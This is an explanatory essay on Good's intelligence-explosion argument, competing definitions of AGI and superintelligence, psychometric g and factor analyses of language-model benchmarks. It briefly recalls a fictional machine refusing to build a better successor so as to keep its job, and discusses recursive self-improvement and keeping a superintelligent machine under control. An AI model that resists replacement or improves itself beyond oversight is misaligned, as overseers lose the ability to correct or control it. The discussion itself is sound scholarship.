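# Good's intelligence explosion and the meaning of "superintelligence": definitions, numerical measures and their limits

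## Good's ultraintelligent machine and the argument for an explosion

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise of intelligence far beyond the human level, which would happen if machines designed better machines and those machines did the same. The British statistician I. J. Good named the idea in 1965. Writers on artificial intelligence now usually call the result superintelligence, meaning intelligence far greater than human, though they disagree about how much greater and compared with whom. Both terms make sense only if one mind can have more intelligence than another, perhaps a great deal more. Psychologists dispute what people's scores on intelligence tests mean, and there is no agreed scale for a machine more intelligent than every person. Much of the argument about an explosion depends on what one uses instead of such a scale.

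Irving John Good (1916–2009) had a background in codebreaking and probability theory. Cox (2013), in *Good, Irving John [Jack]*, calls him a "statistician and applied philosopher". According to the IEEE Computer Society's *Irving John (Jack) Good*, he was the main statistician under Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, the British wartime codebreaking centre, and worked on two of the earliest computers, Colossus and the Manchester Mark I. His 1965 paper runs to more than fifty pages, most of them about how networks of neurons might store and recall meaning. It discusses the intelligence explosion in one paragraph near the start and a few lines of the conclusions.

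### The argument of 1965

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The rest of the argument takes two more sentences. Spelled out, it runs:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
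3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.
5. The explosion would leave human intelligence far behind.
6. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Few people would deny that designing machines takes intellect, and it follows that an ultraintelligent machine could design better ones, at least if "better" means better than people can design. Good then says that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but he hasn't shown how many rounds of design there will be, how much each will improve the machines or how long it will take.

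Good's claim that human intelligence would fall far behind also adds less than it seems to, because the ultraintelligent machine is by definition far ahead of people before it has designed anything, and the explosion can only widen that lead.

Why expect such a machine in the first place? Good was answering B. V. Bowden, who had remarked on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, since the usual method of making human brains is easier. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary intellect would be a waste of money. But if engineers could build one, he thought it "fairly probable" that at double the cost they could build an ultraintelligent one. (The conclusions put the chance of success within the twentieth century above one half.)

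The factor of two here measures money, and Good gave no figure for the intelligence that the money would buy. The one unit he invented, the "megakeynes", also measures value. An estimate of the time put the economist J. M. Keynes's worth to the world at no less than 100,000 million pounds. Good valued the machine at a million times that, or 10<sup>17</sup> pounds, but added that he was uncertain whether the value would be positive or negative.

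### What the definition compares

Under Good's definition, an ultraintelligent machine performs every intellectual activity far better than every person does. This requires a separate comparison for each activity and person, and the definition does not combine these comparisons into an overall score.

Because Good's definition requires a machine to surpass people at every intellectual activity, nobody has to decide how much skill at chess is worth relative to skill at poetry. But a machine that beat everyone at mathematics and at designing machines while writing mediocre verse would not be ultraintelligent, and the definition could not rank it against a rival with the opposite strengths. Nor can it rank two machines that both qualify, or measure how far apart they are. Good's argument needs such a measure, because an explosion is supposed to be a series of ultraintelligent machines, each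 well beyond the last.

Good's definition also doesn't specify how much better than people a machine must be to "far surpass" them. A careful adult already plays noughts and crosses perfectly, so no machine can play it far better. Theלdefinition therefore has to be limited to activities in which the best human performance leaves room for improvement. Readers must also decide whether a machine surpasses people by being faster, making fewer mistakes or having better ideas.

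Good didn't list "all the intellectual activities", but he clearly meant the phrase broadly. He expected the machine to handle ordinary language, to translate, and perhaps to produce "fine prose and poetry at high speed". The modern term for this breadth is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means competence across a wide range of cognitive tasks at roughly the human level. Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition* recounts that people coined the term after "AI" had come to include "narrow" programs, which do a single job such as reading handwriting or playing chess. Good's machine must have the same breadth as an AGI, but it must also far surpass people at every intellectual activity.

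"Any man however clever" means that the machine has to beat the best person at each activity, such as the best mathematician at mathematics and the best poet at poetry. This is a much harder test than beating one very clever all-rounder.

Good's argument also depends on what the "better machines" are better at. A successor might be cheaper, faster or more reliable than its designer without being more intelligent. For the process to continue, each machine has to be better than its designer at designing machines. Other improvements carry over to the next round only if they help with that.

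Researchers today compare AI systems with each other, and sometimes with people, using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. Good proposed no benchmark for ultraintelligence, but he noticed a problem that affects them. In ordinary chess, a program might beat a grandmaster with a stored opening trap, which he called "a hollow victory". He suggested shuffling the pieces on the back rank before each game, while keeping the two bishops on squares of opposite colours. This gives 1,440 essentially different starting positions, so memorised openings are of little use and players have to work out their moves. Similarly, a high score on any test of machine intelligence is good evidence of ability only if the machine could not have got it by recall.

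### The earlier versions

Good had made the argument before, and the earlier version was better in one respect, because it required the machine only to be good enough at design, not to surpass every human at everything. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, the text of a lecture at IBM, Good (1959) supposes that people have built a machine that is "good enough", at a cost of perhaps 100 million dollars. They can then use it to design an even better one, and at this point an explosion "will clearly occur".

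The argument requires only that the machine be skilled at designing machines. The 1965 version also makes it superior at poetry, translation and chess, but the reasoning doesn't depend on those abilities. An explosion could therefore begin with a machine that falls well short of ultraintelligence. The 1959 wording is weak because it relies on the phrase "good enough", which presumably means good enough to design a machine better than itself. If so, the first step of the argument is a premise that Good has given no reason to believe.

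In the lecture, Good also made a claim about speed that he left out of the later paper. He thought that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was near a "critical size", and he inferred that the transition from having no very good machine to having a great many exceedingly good ones would be very short. *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas about the dangers of AI, records a similar thought from the mathematician John von Neumann in 1949. Von Neumann held that automata below a critical size can only build automata simpler than themselves, while above that size the process can become "explosive". He was speaking of complexity, though, and a more complex machine is not necessarily more intelligent.

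Good soon departed from his premise about usefulness. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, allows that machines might stall at a modest level of intelligence and still be "fantastically useful" for information retrieval. If machines can be that useful well below the critical size, the transition need not be short.

The 1962 essay is the only one of the three texts to describe a route. A human baby, Good observed, is the product of billions of years of evolution, of which only about a million passed in human form. He concluded that the main problem was to build a machine with the "latent intelligence" of a small lizard. From there:

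- at many times the expense, engineers could probably match the latent intelligence of a baby;
- with "a further small percentage increase in cost" they could reach a baby Newton, and better;
- they could then educate the machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a machine "far more economical and larger".

By "latent" intelligence Good means the capacity to learn, since a newborn Newton can do no physics. His evidence is thin but not unreasonable. If evolution needed so little of its time to get from early humans to Newton, the extra machinery may be slight. But although his ranking puts the lizard, the baby and Newton in order and gives a cost for each, it doesn't show how much intelligence the next small increase in cost would add above Newton. The explosion is supposed to happen in that range, where there is no animal or person to compare with.

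### From a better machine to an explosion

Good (1965) did not explain why a machine that can design better machines than people can should also be able to design one better than itself. Chalmers (2010) supplies this step in *The Singularity*. If the machine is a better designer than any human, it can design something more intelligent than the most intelligent machine that humans can design. Since humans designed the machine, its best design must be more intelligent than it is. The same reasoning applies to its successor.

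The repair works only if a better designer always produces a more intelligent machine. A better designer might produce the same best machine as people would, only sooner and at lower cost. This would happen if machine intelligence had a limit that human engineers could already reach.

The process Chalmers describes is called recursive self-improvement because each intelligent system builds a more capable successor, which then builds the next. Good recalled a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. He replied that such a machine could still improve itself little by little "by acquiring new equipment".

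Even if each machine can design a better one, an intelligence explosion does not have to follow. Suppose intelligence could be measured on a scale and the first machine scored 100. It designs a successor that scores 110, which designs one at 115, which designs one at 117.5, with each gain half the previous one. However long the series continues, every machine will be better than its designer, but none will reach 120. Alternatively, each gain could stay at ten points while each design takes twice as long as the one before, because the easy improvements have gone. If the first design takes a year, the first ten take 1,023 years.

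Good offered no reason to rule these cases out. Yudkowsky, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), starts from Good's paragraph and treats as the open problem how much more intelligence a mind gains by using the intelligence it has to improve itself. The forum post *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* presents the pessimistic possibility. If each gain takes far more computing and research time than it is worth, a rational machine may do better to pursue its goals with the intelligence it already has, or to put its resources into something else, such as better sensors. Neither possibility refutes Good, but his "unquestionably" is too strong while both remain open.

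The lack of a unit of intelligence is a problem for sceptics too. The figures above assume a scale that nobody has supplied, and without one there is no fact about whether a step from one machine to the next is smaller than the step before it. People can, however, measure times and costs directly.

Good's own definition of "explosive" is measurable in this way. A note to the 1962 essay explains that he means "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science". He was describing scientific progress, and he expected medicine, for example, to make giant strides every month. The standard is fairly clear, since the new rate of progress can be compared with the fastest on record. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a similar measure, a century of technological progress in a few years. But science could speed up this much without the machines becoming more intelligent, if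 enough of them worked on enough problems. Good was writing of an *intelligence* explosion by 1965, and he did not revise the definition to fit.

Good was also less certain in 1962. In his essay that year, he considered the possibility that machine intelligence has a ceiling, in which case machines would write music and poetry at great speed but without much inspiration. He thought the main hope of an explosive development would then lie in specially bred men and women. A machine would have to surpass these people too to surpass "any man however clever". He called it "odds on" that no ceiling exists, but gave no argument for this.

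One of Good's notes describes a possible ceiling on intelligence. A brain, real or artificial, with more than a certain number of neurons might run into insurmountable problems of organisation, just as a firm or a country can grow too large. Good preferred more mundane explanations of why people are not cleverer: neurons may already be as small as they can be without too much noise, and a larger head would make us top-heavy. A machine in a large building would not face those two limits, but it might still face the problem of organisation.

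One of the volume's editors raised a different doubt in brackets, that some scientific problems may be hard enough to delay even an excellent artificial intelligence for many years. If designing better minds is such a problem, the chain slows down however intelligent its members are.

### Three levels

This section distinguishes three levels of intelligence. *General intelligence* is competence across a wide range of cognitive tasks, at roughly the human level when the term refers to machines. *Superhuman intelligence* exceeds that of the most intelligent human by any margin. *Incomprehensibly greater intelligence* is so far above ours that we could not follow it. Good's 1965 machine is general, and superhuman by a wide margin, but he did not think it would be beyond our understanding. He expected it to learn from a human instructor and later to teach the instructor. He was less confident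 about the machines it would design: "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

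## General intelligence in people and in machines

Psychologists had been writing about general intelligence for sixty years before Good's paper. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. He attributed this to a single factor, which psychologists call *g*. People who write about AGI usually use "general" differently, to mean the range of tasks a system can perform. Others use it to mean the ability to learn new tasks, which is close to what Good called latent intelligence.

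One of these properties can be present without the others. If the pupils in a class who are worst at arithmetic are also worst at reading, the class's marks can have a strong general factor even though no pupil is competent at any subject. A program with a stored answer to every question that people now ask would have enormous breadth but might be unable to learn, whereas a newborn baby can learn a great deal despite being able to do almost nothing.

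### How psychologists extract g

The starting point is a table of correlations. A correlation of 1 means that people's scores on two tests rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means that they show no such tendency. Suppose a large group of people takes three tests, with these results:

| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Arithmetic | 0.56 | 1 | 0.42 |
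| Puzzles | 0.48 | 0.42 | 1 |

In Spearman's model, each score is the sum of a general part, which all the tests share, a part specific to that test, and some luck. If the specific parts are unrelated, two tests correlate only because of *g*. A test's loading is its correlation with *g*, and the correlation between two tests then equals the product of their loadings. The loadings for vocabulary and arithmetic must therefore multiply to 0.56, those for vocabulary and puzzles to 0.48, and those for arithmetic and puzzles to 0.42. This makes the loadings 0.8 for vocabulary, 0.7 for arithmetic and 0.6 for puzzles.

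Squaring a test's loading gives the share of the variance (the spread in people's scores) that *g* accounts for. Here the shares are 64%, 49% and 36%, which average about 50%. That is typical of real intelligence tests, for which *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* gives a range of 40–60%.

Fitting the model to three tests doesn't confirm it, because some set of loadings will fit almost any three positive correlations. A fourth test could show that the model is wrong, since a loading of 0.5 would require correlations of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30 with the other three. Spearman's model failed this kind of check on larger sets of data, and psychologists responded by adding narrower factors, such as verbal and spatial ability, below *g*.

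Many studies of AI instead use principal component analysis. It finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures as much of the total variance as possible, including variance due to luck or specific to one test. For the table above, the first principal component captures 66% of the variance, while *g* accounts for 50%, so percentages from the two methods are not comparable.

Neither calculation depends on how well the group did. If everyone's scores rose by twenty points, the correlations would stay the same, and so would *g*. The factor describes how people differ from one another and supplies no unit in which to say that a whole population, or a machine outside it, has more intelligence. (IQ scores have a related limit, since they rank people against other people.)

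### Does one cause lie behind g?

The statistician Cosma Shalizi accepts the correlations but denies that they are evidence of a general ability. Shalizi (2007) points out in *g, a Statistical Myth* that whenever a set of tests all correlate positively, a leading factor with positive loadings on every test must appear as a matter of algebra, whatever the tests measure. To show how impressive such a factor can look, Shalizi had a computer make up a table of positive correlations among five imaginary tests. One factor described 56% of the variance in that table, and the average over a thousand random tables was 47%.

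Shalizi's second simulation used a model that Godfrey Thomson had devised in the 1910s. It gave each of 1,000 simulated people 2,766 independent abilities. Each of eleven tests added up several hundred of these abilities, and the tests overlapped in the abilities they used. One factor described 48% of the variance, and the results passed a standard statistical check for whether a single factor is enough. The tests correlated because they shared abilities, even though the simulation included no general ability.

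Shalizi also suspected that real tests correlate because psychologists reject any new test that doesn't correlate with the old ones. The blog post *Is Psychometric g a Myth?* has a good answer, which is that several psychologists tried to measure independent abilities and failed. The psychologists who revised the Woodcock–Johnson test in 1989 regarded *g* as a statistical artefact, yet all 29 parts of their test correlated positively, if sometimes very weakly. Positive correlations also appeared among 27 tasks that the psychologist Jean Piaget had invented to study how children develop, with no interest in ranking them.

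A further reply to the claim that *g* is an accident of the choice of tests is that different sets of tests produce almost the same factor. In *Just one g*, Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues (2004) gave 436 adults three sets of tests, which different psychologists had designed around different ideas of what abilities there are, and extracted a general factor from each set. The three factors correlated with one another at 0.99, 0.99 and 1.00. *Still just 1 g* (2008) repeated the finding with five sets.

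This is strong evidence that *g* is stable, but weaker evidence that it has a single cause. Thomson proposed that every test draws at random on one large pool of abilities. If he was right, a vocabulary test from one set would overlap with the tests in another set as much as with those in its own, and the general factors would again nearly coincide. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* calls this sampling theory largely ignored but "not easily dismissed". Another rival explanation, mutualism, holds that separate abilities help each other grow during childhood, as reading helps a child learn arithmetic.

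*A Psychometric Network Analysis of CHC Intelligence Measures* distinguishes psychometric *g*, the statistical factor, from theoretical *g*, a mechanism in the brain that would produce it. Psychologists have established the statistical factor about as firmly as anything in their field. They still disagree about whether a single mechanism, which an engineer could copy and enlarge, exists.

### Factor studies of language models

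Researchers can run the same analysis on AI systems, with models in place of people and benchmarks in place of tests. *Revealing the Structure of Language Model Capabilities* (Burnell et al., 2023) found three factors. *Evidence of Interrelated Cognitive-like Capabilities in Large Language Models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) covered twenty times as many models and found one dominant factor.

The 2026 studies mostly agree with Ilić and Gignac. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) finds a single factor, then looks for what it does not capture. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) collects published scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, of which 19 had scores on all five main benchmarks. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) uses a public leaderboard as of 6 July 2026, on which a single operator had run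 every test. Its sample consists of configurations, each of which is one model at one setting of reasoning effort. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) uses answers to individual questions to compare six possible structures.

| Study | Models | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | three factors |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | one factor, 66% of variance |
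| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | one factor, 75% of variance |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | first component, 90% of variance |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | first component, 79% of variance |
| Hardy and colleagues | over 4,000 | 6 | a general factor, plus one for each benchmark |

These percentages are higher than the usual figures for people. Some of the difference comes from using principal components, and the number of factors depends partly on the researcher's rule for when to stop looking for more. Still, a language model that beats a second model on one benchmark will probably beat it on another.

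Zhu also tested how much a single number leaves out by predicting the models' scores on each of four benchmarks of paid professional work and tool use from the other eleven benchmarks. A simple average explained 77% of the variance and a three-factor summary explained 81%, though this improvement disappeared with some other prediction methods. One index therefore summarises the differences among these models quite well, which is some support for using benchmark indices to track progress.

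### What the factor across models might be

If children aged from four to sixteen took tests of reading, arithmetic and drawing, their scores would correlate very strongly, mostly because older children are better at everything. Samples of AI models have the same problem because they mix models from different years. When Krakauer removed the time trend from each benchmark, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. The leading factor in Zhu's data also follows release date closely. Adjusting for date cut its share of the tests' common variance from 75% to 60%, although the margin of error included no fall at all.

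A large factor remains after these adjustments, so time alone doesn't explain it, but model size could. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) points out that language models obey scaling laws: their performance improves regularly as developers increase the number of parameters (a network's adjustable numbers), the data and the computing power. Nothing similar holds among people. Researchers who leave size out of a factor analysis of language models will tend to measure size and call it intelligence. Ilić and Gignac's factor correlated at about 0.6 with the number of parameters. When Kearns built a statistical model in which size influences abilities and abilities influence scores, the dominant factor disappeared.

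This does not necessarily make the factor an illusion. If a larger network is better at everything, size may be a cause of general ability, much as growing up is in children. Hardy and colleagues found that the general factor rises very consistently with size, more so than raw benchmark scores do. But engineers already know a network's size, so they learn little from a factor that merely tracks it.

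Training data is another possible explanation. Krakauer notes that language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, and that companies tune their models to do well on known benchmarks. A company with more and better text on every subject will have a model that is better at every subject, even if the model's skills are unrelated. This is Thomson's theory with documents in place of abilities. Also, many of the models on open leaderboards are modified copies of a few originals, so 4,000 models amount to far fewer than 4,000 independent cases.

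Krakauer argues that skills trade off against each other once the general factor is removed. With the factor removed, 7 of the 10 correlations among the five benchmarks were negative, and the average was −0.24. Arithmetic alone would produce almost exactly this average, so it is not evidence of a trade-off. The factor is close to a plain average of the five scores, and what is left of each model's scores after subtracting their average must add up to roughly zero. With five tests of similar spread, that forces the average correlation to about −0.25. Specific pairs may still be informative, such as advanced mathematics and advanced science, which stay positively correlated.

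The important question for Good's argument is whether improving one ability in a machine, such as designing machines, also improves others, such as medicine and poetry. We can't tell this from correlations across models, because developers normally improve many abilities at once. To find out, researchers would have to train one skill and measure the others.

### Definitions by breadth

Most definitions of AGI ignore correlations and ask how many things a system can do, and how well. Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI*, combine the two questions. They grade performance against adults who have the relevant skill:

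- *emerging*: equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person;
- *competent*: at least as good as the median skilled adult;
- *expert*: at least the 90th percentile;
- *virtuoso*: at least the 99th percentile;
- *superhuman*: better than everyone.

Each level has a narrow version, which covers one task or a limited set of tasks, and a general version, which covers a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The chess program Stockfish is a superhuman narrow system. Morris and colleagues placed the chatbots of 2023 at the emerging level of AGI. A general system has to reach a level on most tasks, whereas Good's ultraintelligent machine had to surpass people on all of them.

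The levels separate breadth from performance, which improves on a single threshold. But they leave open which tasks count and how to weigh them, and what counts as "most" tasks depends on how finely one divides the list. They also make no distinctions beyond the point where Good's explosion starts, so a machine slightly better than the best person and one incomparably better both belong in the top class.

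Hendrycks and colleagues (October 2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, supply a list. They define AGI as an AI that can match or exceed the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They took ten abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a standard classification of human abilities with *g* at the top, and gave each a weight of 10%:

- general knowledge
- reading and writing
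- mathematics
- on-the-spot reasoning
- working memory
- long-term memory storage
- long-term memory retrieval
- visual processing
- auditory processing
- speed

GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, scored 27%, and its 2025 successor, GPT-5, scored about 57%. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics but zero in long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from experience.

The score weights its parts equally by convention, and systems with opposite strengths can have the same total, so 57% doesn't mean a little over half of a human mind. A machine could reach 90% with no ability to form lasting memories, which would be a devastating disability in a person. Full marks mean the level of an educated adult, so the score can't rise when a machine already good at mathematics begins to do mathematics that no person could.

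### Ability profiles

An alternative is to keep the abilities separate, as Zhou and colleagues (2025) do in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. They rate how much each test question demands on 18 scales, which cover such things as attention, reasoning and various kinds of knowledge. A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. The resulting profile can help predict whether the model will succeed at a new task whose demands are known.

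A score of this kind is based on the difficulty of tasks, so unlike a percentile, it doesn't change when better models or cleverer people join the comparison. It can also go above the human level. But a profile of these scores, like Good's definition, can't rank two systems if each is ahead on some scales.

Ability profiles matter more for machines than for people because machines' abilities are very uneven by human standards. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models, most of them released in 2025, versions of tests that neuropsychologists use on patients. In one, a search game, the player looks for tokens hidden in boxes and must avoid reopening boxes that cannot contain one. Eleven human volunteers scored 0.90 out of 1, and 0.98 when they had a record of their earlier moves, so their main difficulty was remembering. The models always had a record of their own moves, yet several scored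 close to zero on the hardest version with pictures. GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when a text description accompanied the picture, although the text added no information.

On pattern puzzles, people did much better with pictures than with strings of symbols, while models did better with symbols. Eleven people is a small sample, and newer models may have closed some of these gaps, but the finding that people and models fail at different points doesn't depend on the exact scores.

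The general factor reflects how scores vary between models, so it can be strong even when each model's abilities are this uneven. Suppose three models score 90, 80 and 70 in mathematics and 30, 20 and 10 in vision. The mathematics and vision scores correlate perfectly, even though every model is far worse at vision. If every model scores zero on some ability, factor analysis can't detect the gap, because a test on which every model gets the same score has no correlation with any other test.

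Tests designed for people can mislead when the candidate is a machine. An examiner can infer a good deal about a person from a few tests because human abilities are correlated. Someone who solves olympiad mathematics problems can almost certainly keep track of which boxes they have opened, but an examiner would need separate evidence to conclude the same about a language model that solves those problems.

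### Are people general?

All these definitions use humans as the example of general intelligence. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that this is a mistake. They say evolution made people good at what survival required, such as walking and seeing, and that people seem general only because they don't notice what they can't do. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player in history, but they think he looks good at chess because everyone else is so bad at it, and a fairly simple program can beat him.

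Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has objected that the human brain is general in a different sense, because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that with realistic amounts of either, people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

They are right, but this shows only that people aren't universal. Few definitions of AGI require competence at every possible problem, though the Legg–Hutter score, a mathematical measure over all computable environments, comes close. Generality is a matter of degree. A person who can learn plumbing, law and Portuguese is more general than a chess program, even if the person plays chess badly.

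Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the "no free lunch" theorem, that no learning method is best for every problem. The theorem gives equal weight to all possible problems, most of which have no pattern to learn. One system might still do very well on the much smaller set of problems that arise in the real world. Their argument about resources has a similar weakness. A system that divides a fixed amount of energy among more tasks has less for each, but this is a serious handicap only if learning one task doesn't help with the others.

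They propose replacing AGI with *superhuman adaptable intelligence*, which can learn to exceed people at anything important that people do, and can also do useful things that people can't. They would judge it by how quickly it learns new tasks. This is close to the AI researcher François Chollet's 2019 definition of intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency", meaning how much skill a system gains from a given amount of experience, allowing for what it already knew. The emphasis on learning is sensible, because a high score on familiar tasks may reflect only a lot of training. Ilić and Gignac made the same point about their own factor, which they thought showed achievement rather than intelligence. But the new term still requires someone to choose a list of important tasks.

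### What "human level" can mean

When machines' abilities are uneven, the point at which they reach "human level" depends on how the term is defined. Suppose successive machines overtake the typical educated adult at mathematics in year 1, at writing in year 3, at vision in year 6 and at long-term memory in year 10. If human level means matching people at most of these abilities, machines reach it in year 6. If it means matching them at all four, machines reach it in year 10, after nine further years of progress in mathematics. The first machine to meet this stricter definition would already exceed the typical adult at everything except its weakest ability, and might be far beyond any person in its strongest.

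Good's 1959 argument required only skill at designing machines, which could emerge at any point in this sequence. If it emerges in year 3, an explosion could begin seven years before any machine counts as an AGI under the strict definition.

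## Superhuman intelligence: better than whom, at what and by how much

A pocket calculator does arithmetic faster and more accurately than any person. As AI Myths' *Superintelligence is coming soon* points out, the calculator is superintelligent if the word only means exceeding human intelligence. People who hope for or fear superintelligence don't have calculators in mind, so a useful definition has to specify which people the machine surpasses, at which tasks and by how much. Good's definition required the machine to "far" surpass everyone at everything. Later writers have changed all three criteria, so a machine can be superintelligent under one definition without coming close under another.

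### The main definitions

Chalmers distinguishes three levels of machine intelligence. *AI* is at least as intelligent as an average human. *AI+* is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. *AI++*, or superintelligence, is far above the human level, and Chalmers suggests a gap at least as large as the one between the most intelligent human and a mouse. Faster thinking alone doesn't move a machine to a higher level. The levels presuppose a measure that gives every system an intelligence value. Chalmers accepts that people may doubt such a measure exists, and adopts it as a simplifying assumption.

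The philosopher Nick Bostrom has given two versions of the most widely used definition of superintelligence. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defines it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills. His 2014 book *Superintelligence*, as quoted in the discussion notes *Superintelligence Reading Group*, defines it more briefly as an intellect that "greatly exceeds" human cognitive performance "in virtually all domains of interest".

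Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) also defines superintelligence in two ways, both of which appear in *Book Review*, a long summary of the book. One definition is an AI that "exceeds every human at almost every mental task". The other is a mind much more capable than any human at almost every kind of prediction and "steering", which means bringing about chosen outcomes.

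The forecasting group AI Futures (2025) defines an artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a system that exceeds the best humans by twice the gap between them and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. *From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), reserves the term for a system that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. An earlier DeepMind scheme, the levels of Morris and colleagues, sets a much lower bar, since a general system at the top level only has to outperform every individual human.

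| Definition | Better than whom | At what | By how much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good (1965) | every person | every intellectual activity | far |
| Chalmers, AI | the average human | intelligence overall | equal or better |
| Chalmers, AI+ | the most intelligent human | intelligence overall | any margin |
| Chalmers, AI++ | the most intelligent human | intelligence overall | far |
| Bostrom (1998) | the best human brains | practically every field | much |
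| Bostrom (2014) | humans | virtually all domains of interest | greatly |
| Morris and colleagues, top level | every person | most non-physical tasks | any margin |
| Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) | every person | almost all prediction and steering | much |
| AI Futures | the best humans | virtually all cognitive tasks | twice the gap between best and median |
| Genewein and colleagues | large groups of experts | virtually all human activities | reliably, and about ten times faster |

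### Better than whom

Chalmers's "most intelligent human" is the one person with the highest overall value, whereas Bostrom's "best human brains in practically every field" belong to many different people. A machine could therefore be AI+ while the best poet, the best mathematician and the best negotiator each still beat it at their own work. To meet Bostrom's definition, it would have to beat all of them. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* notes that no human works at top expert level in everything, and that only a large group of top experts would have this kind of intelligence between them.

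Bostrom's definition compares a superintelligence with one human brain at a time, not with people who work together. He denies that companies or the scientific community are superintelligences. They can do things that no individual can, but they are not intellects, and in many fields they do much worse than one brain. Nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community, for example. Yet Bostrom allows a superintelligence to be "an ensemble of networked computers", which could be enormous.

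Genewein and colleagues remove this imbalance by comparing an ASI with large groups of people, since a single ASI may consist of millions of copies that act in parallel, as today's language models do. Yudkowsky and Soares switch between the two standards. They describe their concern as AI that is "smarter than humanity collectively", but the definition that follows requires only that it exceed every individual human. That condition is much weaker, because a machine that would beat each person separately might still lose to a few thousand people who cooperate.

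### At what

The word "all" makes Good's definition too strict for most purposes. It excludes the machine imagined in the forum post *Characterizing the superintelligence which we are concerned about*, which could cure cancer or conquer the Earth and falls short only at fine cuisine. Later writers avoid this problem by writing "virtually all", "practically every" or "almost every". Yudkowsky and Soares also exempt problems without "room to substantially improve over human performance". This exempts games like noughts and crosses, which people can already play perfectly.

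A definition that uses the words "virtually all" allows a system to fail at machine design as well as at cooking, though only failure at machine design would prevent an intelligence explosion. AI Futures sets an unusually precise threshold, but it allows the same exception. Its ASI, if placed in the present day with a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States at the required level. AI researchers hold far fewer than 5% of those jobs, so a system could pass even if it were useless at designing AI, the only skill that Good's argument needs. The problem doesn't arise in AI Futures' forecasts, because AI masters AI research before it becomes an ASI.

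### By how much

Most entries in the table's last column are adverbs, such as "far", "much" and "greatly". They exclude a machine that is barely better than the best person, but two people could both read the definition correctly and still disagree about almost any other case.

*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) replaces the adverb with a statistical test. The machine and a team of experts attempt the same tasks, and in every family of tasks the machine's average lead, divided by the standard error of that lead, must reach a threshold such as 2. But the standard error shrinks as the number of tasks grows. Suppose the machine leads by an average of 1 point out of 100, and the lead varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 10. On 100 tasks the standard error is 1, so the ratio is 1 and the machine fails. On 400 similar tasks with the same average lead,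 the standard error is 0.5, so the ratio is 2 and the machine passes, although it is no better than before. A lead that passes the test is probably not due to luck, but it can still be tiny.

The same scale also requires a superintelligence to improve itself at an increasing rate, which makes an explosion part of the definition. A machine that outclassed every expert team in the world but had stopped improving would not be a superintelligence. Under this definition, we also could no longer ask, as Good did, whether a sufficiently capable machine would set off an explosion.

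AI Futures measures its margin in standard deviations. Its forecasters first ask what percentage of people the machine surpasses. Because there may be no real person as good as the machine, they imagine drawing an unlimited number of people from parallel Earths. They convert the percentage into standard deviations above the median, as if ability followed a bell curve. If the best human is 4 standard deviations above the median, an ASI has to be 8 above the best human, or 12 above the median. On a bell curve, about one person in 30,000 is at least 4 standard deviations above the median, and fewer than one in 10<sup>32</sup> is at least 12 above it. Only about 10<sup>11</sup> people have ever lived.

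AI Futures takes the median from an imaginary profession in which everyone who took the SAT, the American college admission test, has been trained to do the job. If it used the median of the actual profession, an ASI would need a smaller lead in very selective professions, where the gap between the median member and the best is small.

This attempts to quantify "much", but nobody knows what a person at 12 standard deviations could do, so the figure can't be checked. It also gives a strange result if human biology puts a ceiling on ability, because a machine just above the ceiling would surpass everyone on every parallel Earth. Its percentage would be 100, which converts to infinitely many standard deviations, so it would satisfy any margin, however small its actual lead.

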